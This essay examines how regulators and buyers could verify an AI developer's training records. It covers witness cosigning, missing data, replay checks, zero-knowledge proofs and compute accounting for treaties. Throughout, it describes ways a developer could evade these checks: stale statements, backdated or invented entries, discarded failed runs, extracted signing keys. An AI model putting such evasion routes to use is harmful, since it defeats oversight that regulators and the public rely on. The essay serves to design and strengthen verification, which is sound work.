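Fortress, from October 2026, uses people's contacts instead of a lottery. Each period, the company sends every user a signed hash. The user's software signs the hash it received and asks the company to forward it to the user's contacts and their contacts. If two people have different hashes for the same period, both signed by the company, they have a conflict proof. If an expected message is missing or a signature fails, the software asks the user to check with a direct contact outside the company's service.

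Replacing a key after someone loses a phone is the difficult part, because the company carries all the messages and could give the person's contacts a false key, cutting the person off without anyone noticing. In Fortress, a direct contact normally accepts a new key only after more than half of the person's contacts have signed a hash that covers it. The owner of the new phone also has to reach at least one contact directly, for instance by scanning a code in person. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that no design can avoid this step.

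Fortress accepts two other kinds of proof against the company. One is a signed proof about a user's key that doesn't match the company's signed hash. The other is a pair of signed notices showing that the same user changed keys twice within five periods, which the rules forbid.

Any split is guaranteed to leave at least one honest user with proof of it, assuming that everyone is online in every period, that nobody's contacts ever change, and that an attacker has compromised at most one person in any user's neighborhood of contacts. Kucherenko and colleagues present the scheme as a first demonstration that the idea can work, not as a system ready to use.

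Readers of training records have an easier problem in one respect, because a regulator and a customer can write to each other without going through the developer. But they lack a network for comparing roots. If European readers compare roots only with each other, and American readers do the same, the developer can show each group a different version indefinitely. A single link between the groups would be enough to expose the conflict, as long as each group compares roots internally and passes them on. Auditing firms with clients in both regions could provide that link if their contracts let them share a root hash.

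## Availability, freshness and missing entries

If the regulator and the buyer compare their statements about Run 17 and both hold the same root with five valid witness signatures, they know that the developer gave them the same record. But they can't tell whether the training data and weight snapshots behind it still exist, because the witnesses signed without seeing them.

As Mih points out, this also means that nobody can get a particular entry from a witness. The developer, or someone else with a copy, has to provide it. The IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates describes how a dishonest certificate authority could exploit this by running a consistent log but refusing to hand over some entries. Every consistency proof would still pass. The same problem arises in blockchains, many of which save space by recording only hashes. In *ACeD*, Sheng, Xue and colleagues (2020) call it a stalling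 attack, in which the hash is on the chain but possibly no honest participant has the data.

### A dataset that no longer exists

Training data is already missing in one dispute, in which authors suing OpenAI allege that it trained on pirated books from an online library called LibGen. The company deleted two collections, called Books1 and Books2, in 2022, a year before any lawsuit, according to Annese's *NYC judge* in the New York Daily News, which is also suing OpenAI. The collections reportedly held more than 100,000 books. OpenAI has said that these are the only training datasets it ever deleted, and at first gave "non-use" as the reason. In a letter quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 2 datasets* (2025), its lawyer wrote that the company stopped using them for training in late 2021.

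A witnessed training record wouldn't have restored the books. But if someone had kept every document's hash and salt, an author could still have checked whether the collection contained an exact copy of a particular book.

### Three different failures

Missing data is only one way a certified record can let a reader down. The developer can also pass off an old statement as the current one. For example, it might show the buyer a genuine certificate for position 600 when entry 655 has since corrected the license of a dataset. Or an engineer might add a folder of books to the training data one Saturday and never log it. Dates, a maximum interval between statements, and numbering each help with different failures:

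| Failure | Witness timestamps | Maximum interval | Numbered entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can obtain an entry or its files | No help | No help | Identify which entry is missing |
| The reader holds an old statement | Show its age | Sets how old is too old | Help if the reader learns of a higher position elsewhere |
| The developer never entered an event | No help, but limit backdating | No help, but limits backdating | Help if someone other than the developer assigned the numbers |

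### Kept on an old statement

A witness that has signed position 700 won't sign 600 again. But a witness that the developer hasn't contacted since 600 will still sign 600 with today's date, which is correct if the run has stalled. The buyer therefore has to check the dates on all five signatures it relies on.

Suppose witnesses 1 to 5 signed position 700 on Monday, and the developer wants to keep showing the buyer position 600. On Wednesday, only witnesses 6 and 7 can honestly sign 600 with a current date. Even if witnesses 4 and 5 are dishonest and sign 600 too, it has only four fresh signatures. A buyer that requires five signatures less than a day old will notice the problem, but one that checks only the newest date won't, because witness 6 can supply a current one.

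Only dated signatures protect against old statements. In the IETF draft, the signatures inside website certificates have their time set to zero, since a certificate carries its own expiry date. A developer that copied that format for training records would lose this protection.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves open a related problem, described in a last section marked as still to be done. A log could show monitors a stale view while ordinary users see a newer one. In Run 17, the buyer might hold a certificate for position 700 while the regulator still has one for 600, and the disputed books might be in entry 680. Both certificates are genuine and consistent with each other, so nobody could build a conflict proof from them.

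The specification suggests that monitors may need more signatures than ordinary users do. Some logs could collect the extra signatures in the background. For logs that couldn't, witnesses might have to deal with monitors directly. The designers haven't settled on a mechanism, partly because they don't want to make witnesses expensive to run.

A regulator can also use the query that reveals a witness's lost state to check for newer statements. It sends each witness the statement it holds for position 600, with the old position given as zero. If a witness replies that it last signed for position 700, the regulator knows to demand that statement from the developer. The reply is unsigned, so the regulator can use it as a lead but not as evidence.

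### Events that never became entries

The developer numbers entries in a training record as it adds them, so an event it leaves out gets no number and creates no gap.

In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of numbering on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. Each device numbers its own status reports. A central machine collects the reports and periodically signs a checkpoint that lists the range of numbers it received from each device. In each of 200 trials per checkpoint interval, the researchers removed one report at random, and the next checkpoint always exposed the gap. The median delay before detection was 36 reports with a checkpoint every 64 reports, and about 2,000 with one every 4,096.

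In an earlier version of the design, the central machine could omit a report while keeping the total right and leaving no gap in the range. If device A sent reports 1 to 5, the machine could replace report 3 with another report and still declare that it held A's reports 1 to 5. Das and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate root hash for each device's reports, which anyone who holds those reports can recompute. An auditor who has only the chain of checkpoints can't do that, so the chain alone doesn't reveal every omission.

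An AI developer both writes and collects the reports, so it can renumber them to hide a missing one. The method would help only where somebody else does the numbering. When a developer rents its chips, for instance, the cloud company could issue numbered daily reports of which machines ran the job, and keep copies. The training record would then need a separate root for those reports, which the cloud company could check. A developer that owns its data centers has no such partner. Even then, training steps are fairly well covered, because segments are numbered by step and each must start from the final weights of the previous one. But human decisions, such as waiving a rule for a doubtful source, have no natural order that would expose a missing one.

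Outsiders who contribute entries can protect themselves with receipts. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype log for decisions made by AI systems in use. The log returns a signed receipt with each record's number, which the holder can later use to demand the matching record. The receipt also states whether the log saved the record to disk before replying. Saving before replying cut the prototype's speed from about 27,000 records a second to about 240, which is still far more than a training record needs. An auditor who submits a letter about the second dataset should accept only a receipt that confirms the letter was saved.

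Beshane's prototype doesn't protect against an operator who restores an older, valid copy of the whole log. Witnesses would catch the rollback if they had signed a later position. They can't help if the developer ignores an auditor's letter and gives no receipt, so the auditor should also send a copy to the regulator.

### Why nobody can prove that data is missing

Two conflicting signatures prove equivocation to anyone, but no similar proof exists for withheld data. Feist (2019) makes this point about blockchains in *Primer on data availability checks*. Suppose a customer complains that the developer won't provide the files behind entry 212, but the files are there when the regulator looks. Either the developer uploaded them after the complaint, or the customer raised a false alarm. Nobody else can tell which, so nobody can fairly punish either side. For the same reason, *Cryptoeconomic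 Security for Data Availability Committees* (2022) finds it unclear how a blockchain could confiscate deposits from committee members who have the data but refuse to release it.

Feist proposes that users download random pieces themselves. This catches someone who withholds half of the data but usually misses someone who withholds a little. If one document in every thousand is missing, a random sample of 100 will have no missing documents about 90% of the time.

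An erasure code fixes this by adding redundant pieces. For example, if the data are 3 and 5, the straight line through 3 at point 0 and 5 at point 1 reaches 7 at point 2 and 9 at point 3. The developer stores all four numbers, and any two of them determine the line and therefore the original data. Real codes do the same with many more pieces. To hide even one document, the developer has to withhold more than half of the pieces, and a sample of 100 would miss every withheld piece with a probability below 1 in 10^30.

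The code doubles the storage, and somebody has to check that the developer computed the extra pieces correctly. The code also suits public data better than secret data. An auditor could sample in private, but would learn only that the developer had the data that day, and the developer could still refuse everyone access the next day.

A regulator has an advantage over a blockchain here because it can rule on whether a developer has delivered the requested files. It can require the developer to upload them to the regulator's own server, which issues a dated receipt, and treat files without a receipt as undelivered. The rules should also separate the deadline for making an entry from the deadline for producing it. People who run certificate logs have struggled with this distinction. In the mailing-list thread *Maximum Merge Delay*, a participant asks what a log must do after promising to include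 a certificate within a set time. The minimum is a signed root that covers the certificate, but it is less clear what follows if nobody can download the entry. A later thread, *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, suggests treating a download failure at some logs as a separate fault from a missed deadline. For training records, a developer might have one day to make an entry and a week to produce the files behind it.

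### Witnesses that keep a full copy

C2SP also specifies mirrors, in *Transparency Log Mirrors*. The log first sends the mirror a new statement, which the mirror checks as a witness would but doesn't yet sign as a mirror. The log then uploads the new entries in groups of up to 256, each with a proof that ties it to the statement's root. The mirror signs only after it has safely stored every entry up to the new position. By signing, the mirror also claims that it holds the contents and has made them accessible.

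A reader that requires a mirror's signature doesn't have to prove that the developer withheld an entry, because the mirror doesn't sign when an entry is missing. The IETF draft notes that this also lets browsers require less of the certificate authority's own server. The mirrors then have to stay online, which is a reason to have more than one.

Mirrors of this kind publish their copies, so they don't suit a developer's confidential training records. A regulator could instead run a private mirror, with its own key and a published explanation that its signature means "held for authorities only". The protocol also stores the length of each entry in two bytes, which limits each entry to 65,535 bytes. A dataset or weight snapshot fits only as a hash, unless the developer splits it into pieces, which would take over 180 million entries for a 12-terabyte snapshot. A private mirror would therefore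 preserve the developer's description of the run, but not the files needed to check it.

### How much there is to keep

Leading developers publish few of the relevant figures, so this estimate assumes a model with a trillion weights, 30 trillion tokens of data in documents averaging 1,000 tokens, and a 100-day run. Each snapshot includes the optimizer state and uses four bytes per number.

| What to keep | Calculation | Approximate size |
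|---|---|---|
| Entries in the record | 10,000 at 1 kilobyte | 10 megabytes |
| Hash of every document | 30 billion at 32 bytes | 1 terabyte |
| Training data | 30 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 120 terabytes |
| Daily snapshots | 100 at 12 terabytes | 1,200 terabytes |
| Hourly snapshots | 2,400 at 12 terabytes | 29,000 terabytes |

Seven witnesses could easily store the entries, and even the document hashes would fit on one disk per witness. One or two well-equipped institutions could store the training data. Hourly snapshots would fill almost a thousand 30-terabyte disks, and sending them out as the run produced them would take a constant 27 gigabits per second. Schemes that also save the intermediate values between layers, like the enclave design described earlier, would need much more.

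With fewer snapshots, each check takes more computation. An examiner who wants to check one hour of training from daily snapshots may have to re-run up to a day of it, about 1% of the whole run. Hourly snapshots reduce that to about 0.04%. A longer re-run also drifts further from the original.

### Custodians and retention duties

The developer could deposit the large files with a trusted custodian, such as a national laboratory. A snapshot from late in the run is nearly the finished model, so thieves might target the custodian's storage. The developer should therefore encrypt the files first and split the key among several organizations, so that none of them can read the files alone.

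The custodian can't tell an encrypted snapshot from random noise. The record should therefore include a hash of each encrypted file and of its original, and examiners should open a few files at random. The chance of catching a fake is calculated the same way as for faked training segments. Holding the data also burdens the custodian, who might be sued if it includes pirated books.

The cheaper alternative is to legally require the developer to keep its own files. Under the EU's code, developers promise to keep documentation for ten years, but not the datasets and snapshots behind it. The IETF draft recommends that certificate logs keep entries for a period after they expire, such as six months. A training record has no expiry date, so the period would have to start when the developer withdraws the model.

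A developer may also have legal reasons to delete data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) contrasts two American judges. Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently in a general library instead of deleting them after training. Magistrate Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI's deletion of Books1 and Books2 could be evidence of willful infringement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. A district judge later set that order aside, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*.

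A sealed deposit might satisfy both concerns, because the developer's engineers couldn't reuse the books but an examiner could still see them. A court may or may not accept this. If it doesn't, the developer should at least keep the document hashes and their salts, and log the date and reason for the deletion.

A graded duty to keep records seems most practical. Every witness organization willing to sign a confidentiality agreement could hold the entries, and the regulator could hold the document hashes and salts. The developer or a custodian would keep the data and daily snapshots. The developer could delete hourly snapshots once examiners had drawn and copied the segments they wanted.

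### When the developer goes quiet

If the developer has declared a longest gap between statements, witnesses can detect a missing one, but not why it is missing. A reader can narrow down the cause by asking the witnesses and the developer what they have:

| What the reader finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every witness last signed for position 600, and the developer has signed nothing since | The developer has stopped, or its logging system is down |
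| Some witnesses have signed for a later position | The developer is keeping this reader on an old statement |
| The developer has signed a new statement, but too few witnesses answer | Silent witnesses, which the threshold tolerates only up to a point |
| The witnesses answer but refuse the new statement | Possible conflict |

Silence doesn't undo the existing certificates, but anything the developer adds later has no witness until new ones appear.

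A missing entry can undermine the whole record of a training run. When a certificate authority withholds some entries, the IETF draft lets browsers reject only those entries, because their position numbers identify them. But if a developer can't produce one segment of a training run, no examiner can connect the starting weights to the finished model, even if every other segment passes. A missing license document does less damage because it affects only the claims about one dataset.

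A refused consistency proof deserves more suspicion than a missing dataset. The proof is tiny, and the developer needs the same kind to get witness signatures, so size and secrecy are weak excuses for withholding it. A short outage is a fair excuse, but only for a temporary delay. A reader should set a deadline and accept nothing new in the meantime. If the deadline passes without a proof, the reader should treat the record as if the proof had failed. This is a reason for the reader to stop relying on the record, but it wouldn't convince a third party that the developer had equivocated.

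Mih's rule for witnesses is stricter. If a new checkpoint doesn't follow from the last one the witness accepted, the witness must treat this as evidence that the log has changed, never as an error to retry. Taken literally, this could implicate an honest developer. For example, if a witness is offline when the developer signs for position 700, it will still be at 600 when it receives the statement for 800, which lists 700 as its predecessor. The C2SP protocol handles this better because the witness reports its last position and the developer sends a proof from there. Only a developer that can't supply that proof should be under suspicion.

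Courts face the same question when evidence disappears. In July 2026, newspapers suing OpenAI accused it of destroying millions of chat histories and asked for financial penalties and special jury instructions, according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*. OpenAI called the allegations false. American judges can tell a jury to assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but usually only if that party destroyed it on purpose, which is hard to show. A regulator or buyer can avoid arguing over intent by agreeing on the consequences in advance. The contract for Run 17 could state that a proof more than seven days late counts as a breach, whatever the reason.

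## Consistent records can still be false

Suppose Run 17 now has a single record. The regulator and the buyer both hold root 55 with five valid cosignatures, the developer hands over every file they ask for, and the disputed books appear nowhere in it. The buyer might reason like this:

1. Every reader holds the same record.
2. The developer has only added to the record and never changed an entry after signing for it.
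3. Therefore the record describes how the developer trained the model.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the conclusion also depends on each entry having been true when the developer wrote it. Witnesses do not check this.

The developer might invent entries. For example, it could log ten passes over a set of human preferences that it skipped to save time.

The developer might also train exactly as described and then train the finished model on the books for two more days. Because the segments must link up, it then has to add a false segment showing that training on licensed data produced the released weights, and only someone who re-runs that segment will notice.

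A developer might also finish a training run in March and start its record in April, adding an entry a day while the witnesses sign. The witnesses' timestamps would be correct, because they give the day a witness saw each root, not the day the training happened. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that it isn't hard to fake a training history afterwards. For example, a developer could claim that training started from the finished weights.

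Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, found the same limit with small programs that learn by trial and error, for instance to balance a pole. Liu chained the hashes of the logged decisions and replayed the decisions exactly. These checks passed, but Liu notes that replaying a log "cannot establish that the recorder was honest".

Data from outside the company raises a similar problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a secure computer can prove it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. A developer could likewise prove which supplier a dataset came from without showing that the supplier had the right to sell it.

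The two premises do support the weaker conclusion that the developer has given everyone the same account and can't change it later. This matters for Run 17 because its two readers want different things. If the developer leaves the books out to satisfy the regulator, the buyer may wonder how the model learned so much about novels. But a single record doesn't help against a lie that suits every reader. For example, the developer could falsely record that it did safety training, since no reader wants to hear that it was skipped.

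### Early tests of a training history

Choi and colleagues coined the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any method that lets a trainer convince an outsider which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the trainer hands over the ordered training data, the code and a series of weight snapshots. They looked for signs of a fake that take less computation to check than repeating the training run.

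A model's brief memory of recent training text can help expose a false record. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and saved 18 snapshots. Right after each segment of training, the model predicted that segment's text unusually well compared with text it had never seen, and the advantage then faded. An examiner can test 1% of the text from each claimed segment on the snapshots around it. If the advantage doesn't peak right after the claimed segment, the developer probably trained on something else. These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

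They also proposed deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of one document then gives unrelated starting weights and data order. A developer that trained on the books therefore can't later delete them from the list and claim that the shorter list produced the same snapshots.

The memory test works only on text the examiner knows about, so it can't find books the developer never listed, but re-running a segment can. In experiments, re-running exposed a segment with 50% more text of the same kind, and one with 5% more text from a different source. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data during training, and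 it requires the developer to give the examiner its data, weights and code.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that checks a training run while it happens. Its "witness" is a certificate that the trainer produces, not an outside organization as in cosigning. Choi and colleagues also use the word differently, for the series of snapshots, and cryptographers use it for the secret data behind a proof.

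A program runs beside the training code on the trainer's machine and writes an entry for every step. It computes a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, instead of saving a full copy each time.

A sketch of four weights, 5, 2, 7 and 1, might keep only two numbers. One is their sum, 15. The other is a weighted sum, which multiplies the weights by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order before adding them, giving 5 + 4 + 21 + 4 = 34. Changing any single weight changes the sum. Adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the sum at 15 but changes the weighted sum to 33. A change that leaves both numbers the same must alter at least three weights. For example, adding 1, −2 and 1 to the first three weights gives 6, 0, 8 and 1.

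The real system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashes the result. If the sketch keeps *l* numbers per row, any change it misses must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The program sketches the weights, fingerprints the optimizer state and hashes the batch of data.
2. The training code carries out the step, and the program records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
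3. The program hashes what it has recorded to get a random-looking number, which selects about one step in a hundred for replay.
4. If it selects the step, it repeats the declared calculation from the same starting point. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the training code produced.
5. It signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous one, and never uses that signing key again.

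The trainer learns whether the program will replay a step only after the result is in the record. A verifier can then check the certificate without re-running any training. It checks the signatures, that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, and that a sketch of the released weights matches the record.

The certificate also contains a fingerprint of every short passage in the training data, so the verifier can test whether the trainer used a given text. A publisher could check for its books this way, and finding no match would be some evidence that the trainer didn't use them, provided that the list of batches is accurate. Hiding data in the training code is harder because the system limits the size of the code the trainer can declare.

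Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of steps replayed, training the largest model on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They also swapped, added and removed text in the data. The system caught nearly every change large enough, according to earlier research, to plant harmful behavior in a model. In another test, an attacker who could see the sketch tried to change a finished model's behavior without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every reported attempt.

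All of this depends on the program that runs beside the training code. The trainer controls the machine, its memory and its storage, so Liu and Sharma disguise the part of the program that holds the secret keys. They assume that the trainer can't copy that part, imitate it or alter it without breaking the certificate. This is a strong assumption about an AI company with skilled engineers and months to spare. If the trainer extracts the keys, it can sign a certificate for training that never took place. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the assumption, but the system is fast because it uses the disguised program.

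### How much a 1% replay catches

If the program replays each step with probability 1%, an altered step escapes detection with probability 0.99, and *k* altered steps all escape with probability 0.99^*k*. For 300 altered steps, this probability is about 5%.

| Altered steps | Chance that all escape when 1% of steps are replayed | Share of steps to replay for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
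| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

The length of the run doesn't affect the chance of detection. In a run of a million steps, 300 altered steps are only 0.03% of the total, but replaying 1% of the steps still catches at least one of them 95% of the time.

Suppose the disputed collection has 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, and each training step uses 10 million tokens. The books then fill at least 1,000 steps, and the chance that the check misses all of them is at most about 1 in 23,000. But a single book can fit in one step, which the check would miss 99 times out of 100. Replay is therefore much better evidence about large collections than about one author's work.

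A developer that could quietly discard failed attempts would get 300 altered steps through after about 20 tries on average. Liu and Sharma prevent this by having the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Large runs also stop for innocent reasons such as broken hardware, so a strict version of that rule would fail honest developers. A better rule might allow restarts as long as the developer logs each one in the witnessed record. An examiner could then see whether the run repeatedly restarted just after the program had picked a step for replay.

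The table assumes that a replay always exposes an altered step, but Liu and Sharma's proof guarantees less. Suppose the sketch keeps 99 numbers per row and the developer edits 100 weights in one row without changing the sketch. The replay would then catch the edit only if the one weight it checks at random were among those 100, which in a model with 2 billion weights would happen about once in 20 million replays. Training on undeclared text is much harder to hide, because with an optimizer such as Adam it also changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full. The evidence that replays catch direct edits to a few weights comes from the experiments, not the proof.

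### Replay by an outside committee

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assigns the replay to outsiders. It is for companies that pay a cloud firm to adapt an existing model to their own data. The firm saves the training state at regular intervals and, when it finishes, posts a root hash of all those states on a blockchain. It learns which intervals a committee will repeat only after posting the hash.

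Honest results differ slightly from chip to chip, so Su and colleagues measured the differences on ten types of GPU and accept deviations up to three times as large. They compare gradients, the corrections that a batch of data suggests for each weight. Training code often limits or scales these corrections before applying them, so a deviation that looks like rounding noise in the weights can still be obvious in the gradients.

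In tests on language and image models, no attack succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the rule and tried to stay within the allowed difference. Before the limits on that difference were widened threefold, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the wider limits, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals when limits measured on one dataset were applied to another. Checking added 14.3% to the computation. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of nearly 2,000.

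Su and colleagues also found that forged results could pass three earlier checks, including ones based on replay, in at least one test each.

OVIG suits a hired cloud firm better than a developer that wants to keep its data and training method secret, because the committee sees both. It assumes that most of the committee is honest. It isn't designed to catch deviations smaller than the normal differences between chips, or attacks on the optimizer state.

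Their formula for the penalty a cheater should face is useful more widely. Suppose a developer trains its own model and cheating is worth *V* to it but saves no computing cost. If an audit catches cheating with probability *p* and wrongly fails an honest run with probability *e*, honesty pays better when the penalty is larger than

(1 − *p*)*V* / (*p* − *e*).

If the books are worth $100 million to the developer and the audit wrongly fails 0.5% of honest runs, the penalty needed for deterrence is about $5 million when the chance of detection is 95% and about $950 million when it is 10%. A regulator that can't raise its fines therefore has to replay more of the training to raise the chance of detection.

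### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that it carried out a training step correctly while keeping the data and weights private. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can combine the proofs for many steps into one certificate for the whole run. Another kind of proof shows only that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. This proof takes no more work for a longer run, but it wouldn't reveal which data the developer used to get that score.

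In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a verification design for the largest models. They explain that commitments alone aren't enough because the trainer makes all of them and could publish a consistent set for computations that never happened. Their design therefore puts an auditor-controlled device on the cables between the machines to hash the traffic as it passes.

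Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes root hashes of intermediate results. The auditor later picks a step. The developer repeats that step and proves that the committed inputs produce both the committed results and the traffic the device recorded. If the developer runs more steps than it declares, the device records more rounds of traffic than there are declared steps.

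They estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working version could be ready in about three years. They also list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody had yet produced such a proof for a full language model's backward pass, the half of a training step that computes the corrections, in the number formats that GPUs use. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centers, and the device can't monitor traffic inside a single machine.

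An auditor who samples 1,000 of a million steps has only about a 0.1% chance of catching a single bad step. Hardware can also corrupt a computation without anyone cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 100 to 1,000 silent errors would occur in a run of this size, and a cheater could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors.

| Method | Who repeats the work | Added cost | What it can miss |
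|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The examiner, for suspicious segments | 1.3% of computing power, plus any re-run segments | Small amounts of added data |
| Liu and Sharma | A disguised program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time | A few altered steps, or everything if the trainer breaks the program |
| Su and colleagues | An outside committee | 14.3% more computing power | Deviations within the honest differences between chips |
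| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The developer, with a proof | 2–10% (estimated) | A few altered steps, and traffic inside one machine |

Even a complete proof would only connect the committed data to the finished weights. If the entry about a dataset's license is false, the proof will still pass, so the regulator has to check the license with whoever granted it.

### Runs that nobody declared

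An examiner can't replay a run it doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification of an AI treaty into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of computing power were what the developer claimed, and that there were no undeclared uses. The second job means accounting for the chips in known data centers and looking for hidden ones.

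An auditor can compare a developer's training records with the computing time its chips could have provided. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, which could provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its records describe runs that used 30 million, and repairs and idle time explain another 4.3 million. That leaves 8.9 million chip-hours unexplained. If Run 17 took 8 million, the developer could have hidden a second run of the same size.

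Inspectors can estimate total chip use from power meters, without relying on the developer's logs. But the developer can make its records match that total by falsely claiming that Run 17 took 16.9 million chip-hours. Inspectors therefore need to know how long a declared run should take and how much power it should use, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

They describe six sources of evidence that could back each other up:

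- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three could give precise answers, but people could probably get around them until the technology improves, and many of the devices didn't exist when Baker and colleagues wrote. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

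Staff are probably the best source on the disputed books, since an engineer had to copy them onto the machines and may disclose it. Two days of extra training on a small cluster would hardly show in the power figures, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

Inspectors need access to secret material for much of this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could examine such material and release only a harmless final result. It estimates that such a system would take one to four years to develop, and warns that it would have to resist manipulation. AI could also review video from data centers for signs of violations.

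Arms control offers a precedent for combining these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the nuclear safeguards system, which checks countries' accounts of their nuclear material through on-site inspections and environmental samples. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system.

### What one agreed record adds

Replay methods such as SciCheck need the developer to commit to its claims before anyone picks the steps to check. OVIG uses a blockchain for this, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor sign the final link of the developer's hash chain. A quorum certificate could do this for several auditors at once, even if they don't trust each other.

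Auditors can combine their results only if they all hold the same record. If 30 steps were altered and ten auditors each replay a different random 1% of the steps, the probability that they miss every altered step is about 5%, compared with 74% for a single auditor.

An agreed record also makes false entries easier to expose with other evidence. Suppose an engineer shows the regulator an email proving that the books were in the training folder on June 3. If every reader holds the record with root 55, the regulator can show that the entry for June 3 is false, and the buyer knows its own copy has the same false entry. If there were several versions, the developer could produce one that mentions the books and claim it had disclosed them all along.

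The same applies to accounting for chips. A developer with two lists of runs could tell a copyright regulator that a block of chip-hours went to Run 17 and tell treaty inspectors that the same block went to weather forecasting, and each account would add up. A single master record of all the company's runs would force it to give the regulator and the inspectors the same account.

Sometimes an agreed record adds little. A company that pays a cloud firm to train on the company's own data is the only reader of the record, so nobody else can receive a different version. The firm still has to commit to its claims before the checks begin, but it can do that by sending its customer a signed hash. Witnesses also matter less when the developer publishes the data, code and weights, because anyone can download and compare them. And a buyer who only wants to know whether a model translates well should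 test the model, since its training history won't show that.

Witnesses are worth setting up before there are better tests of whether training records are true, because a regulator can apply a new test to an old run only if the developer committed to the run's details at the time and kept the files. If zero-knowledge proofs of training become practical in 2029, it will be too late for a developer to commit to the intermediate results of a run that ended in 2026.
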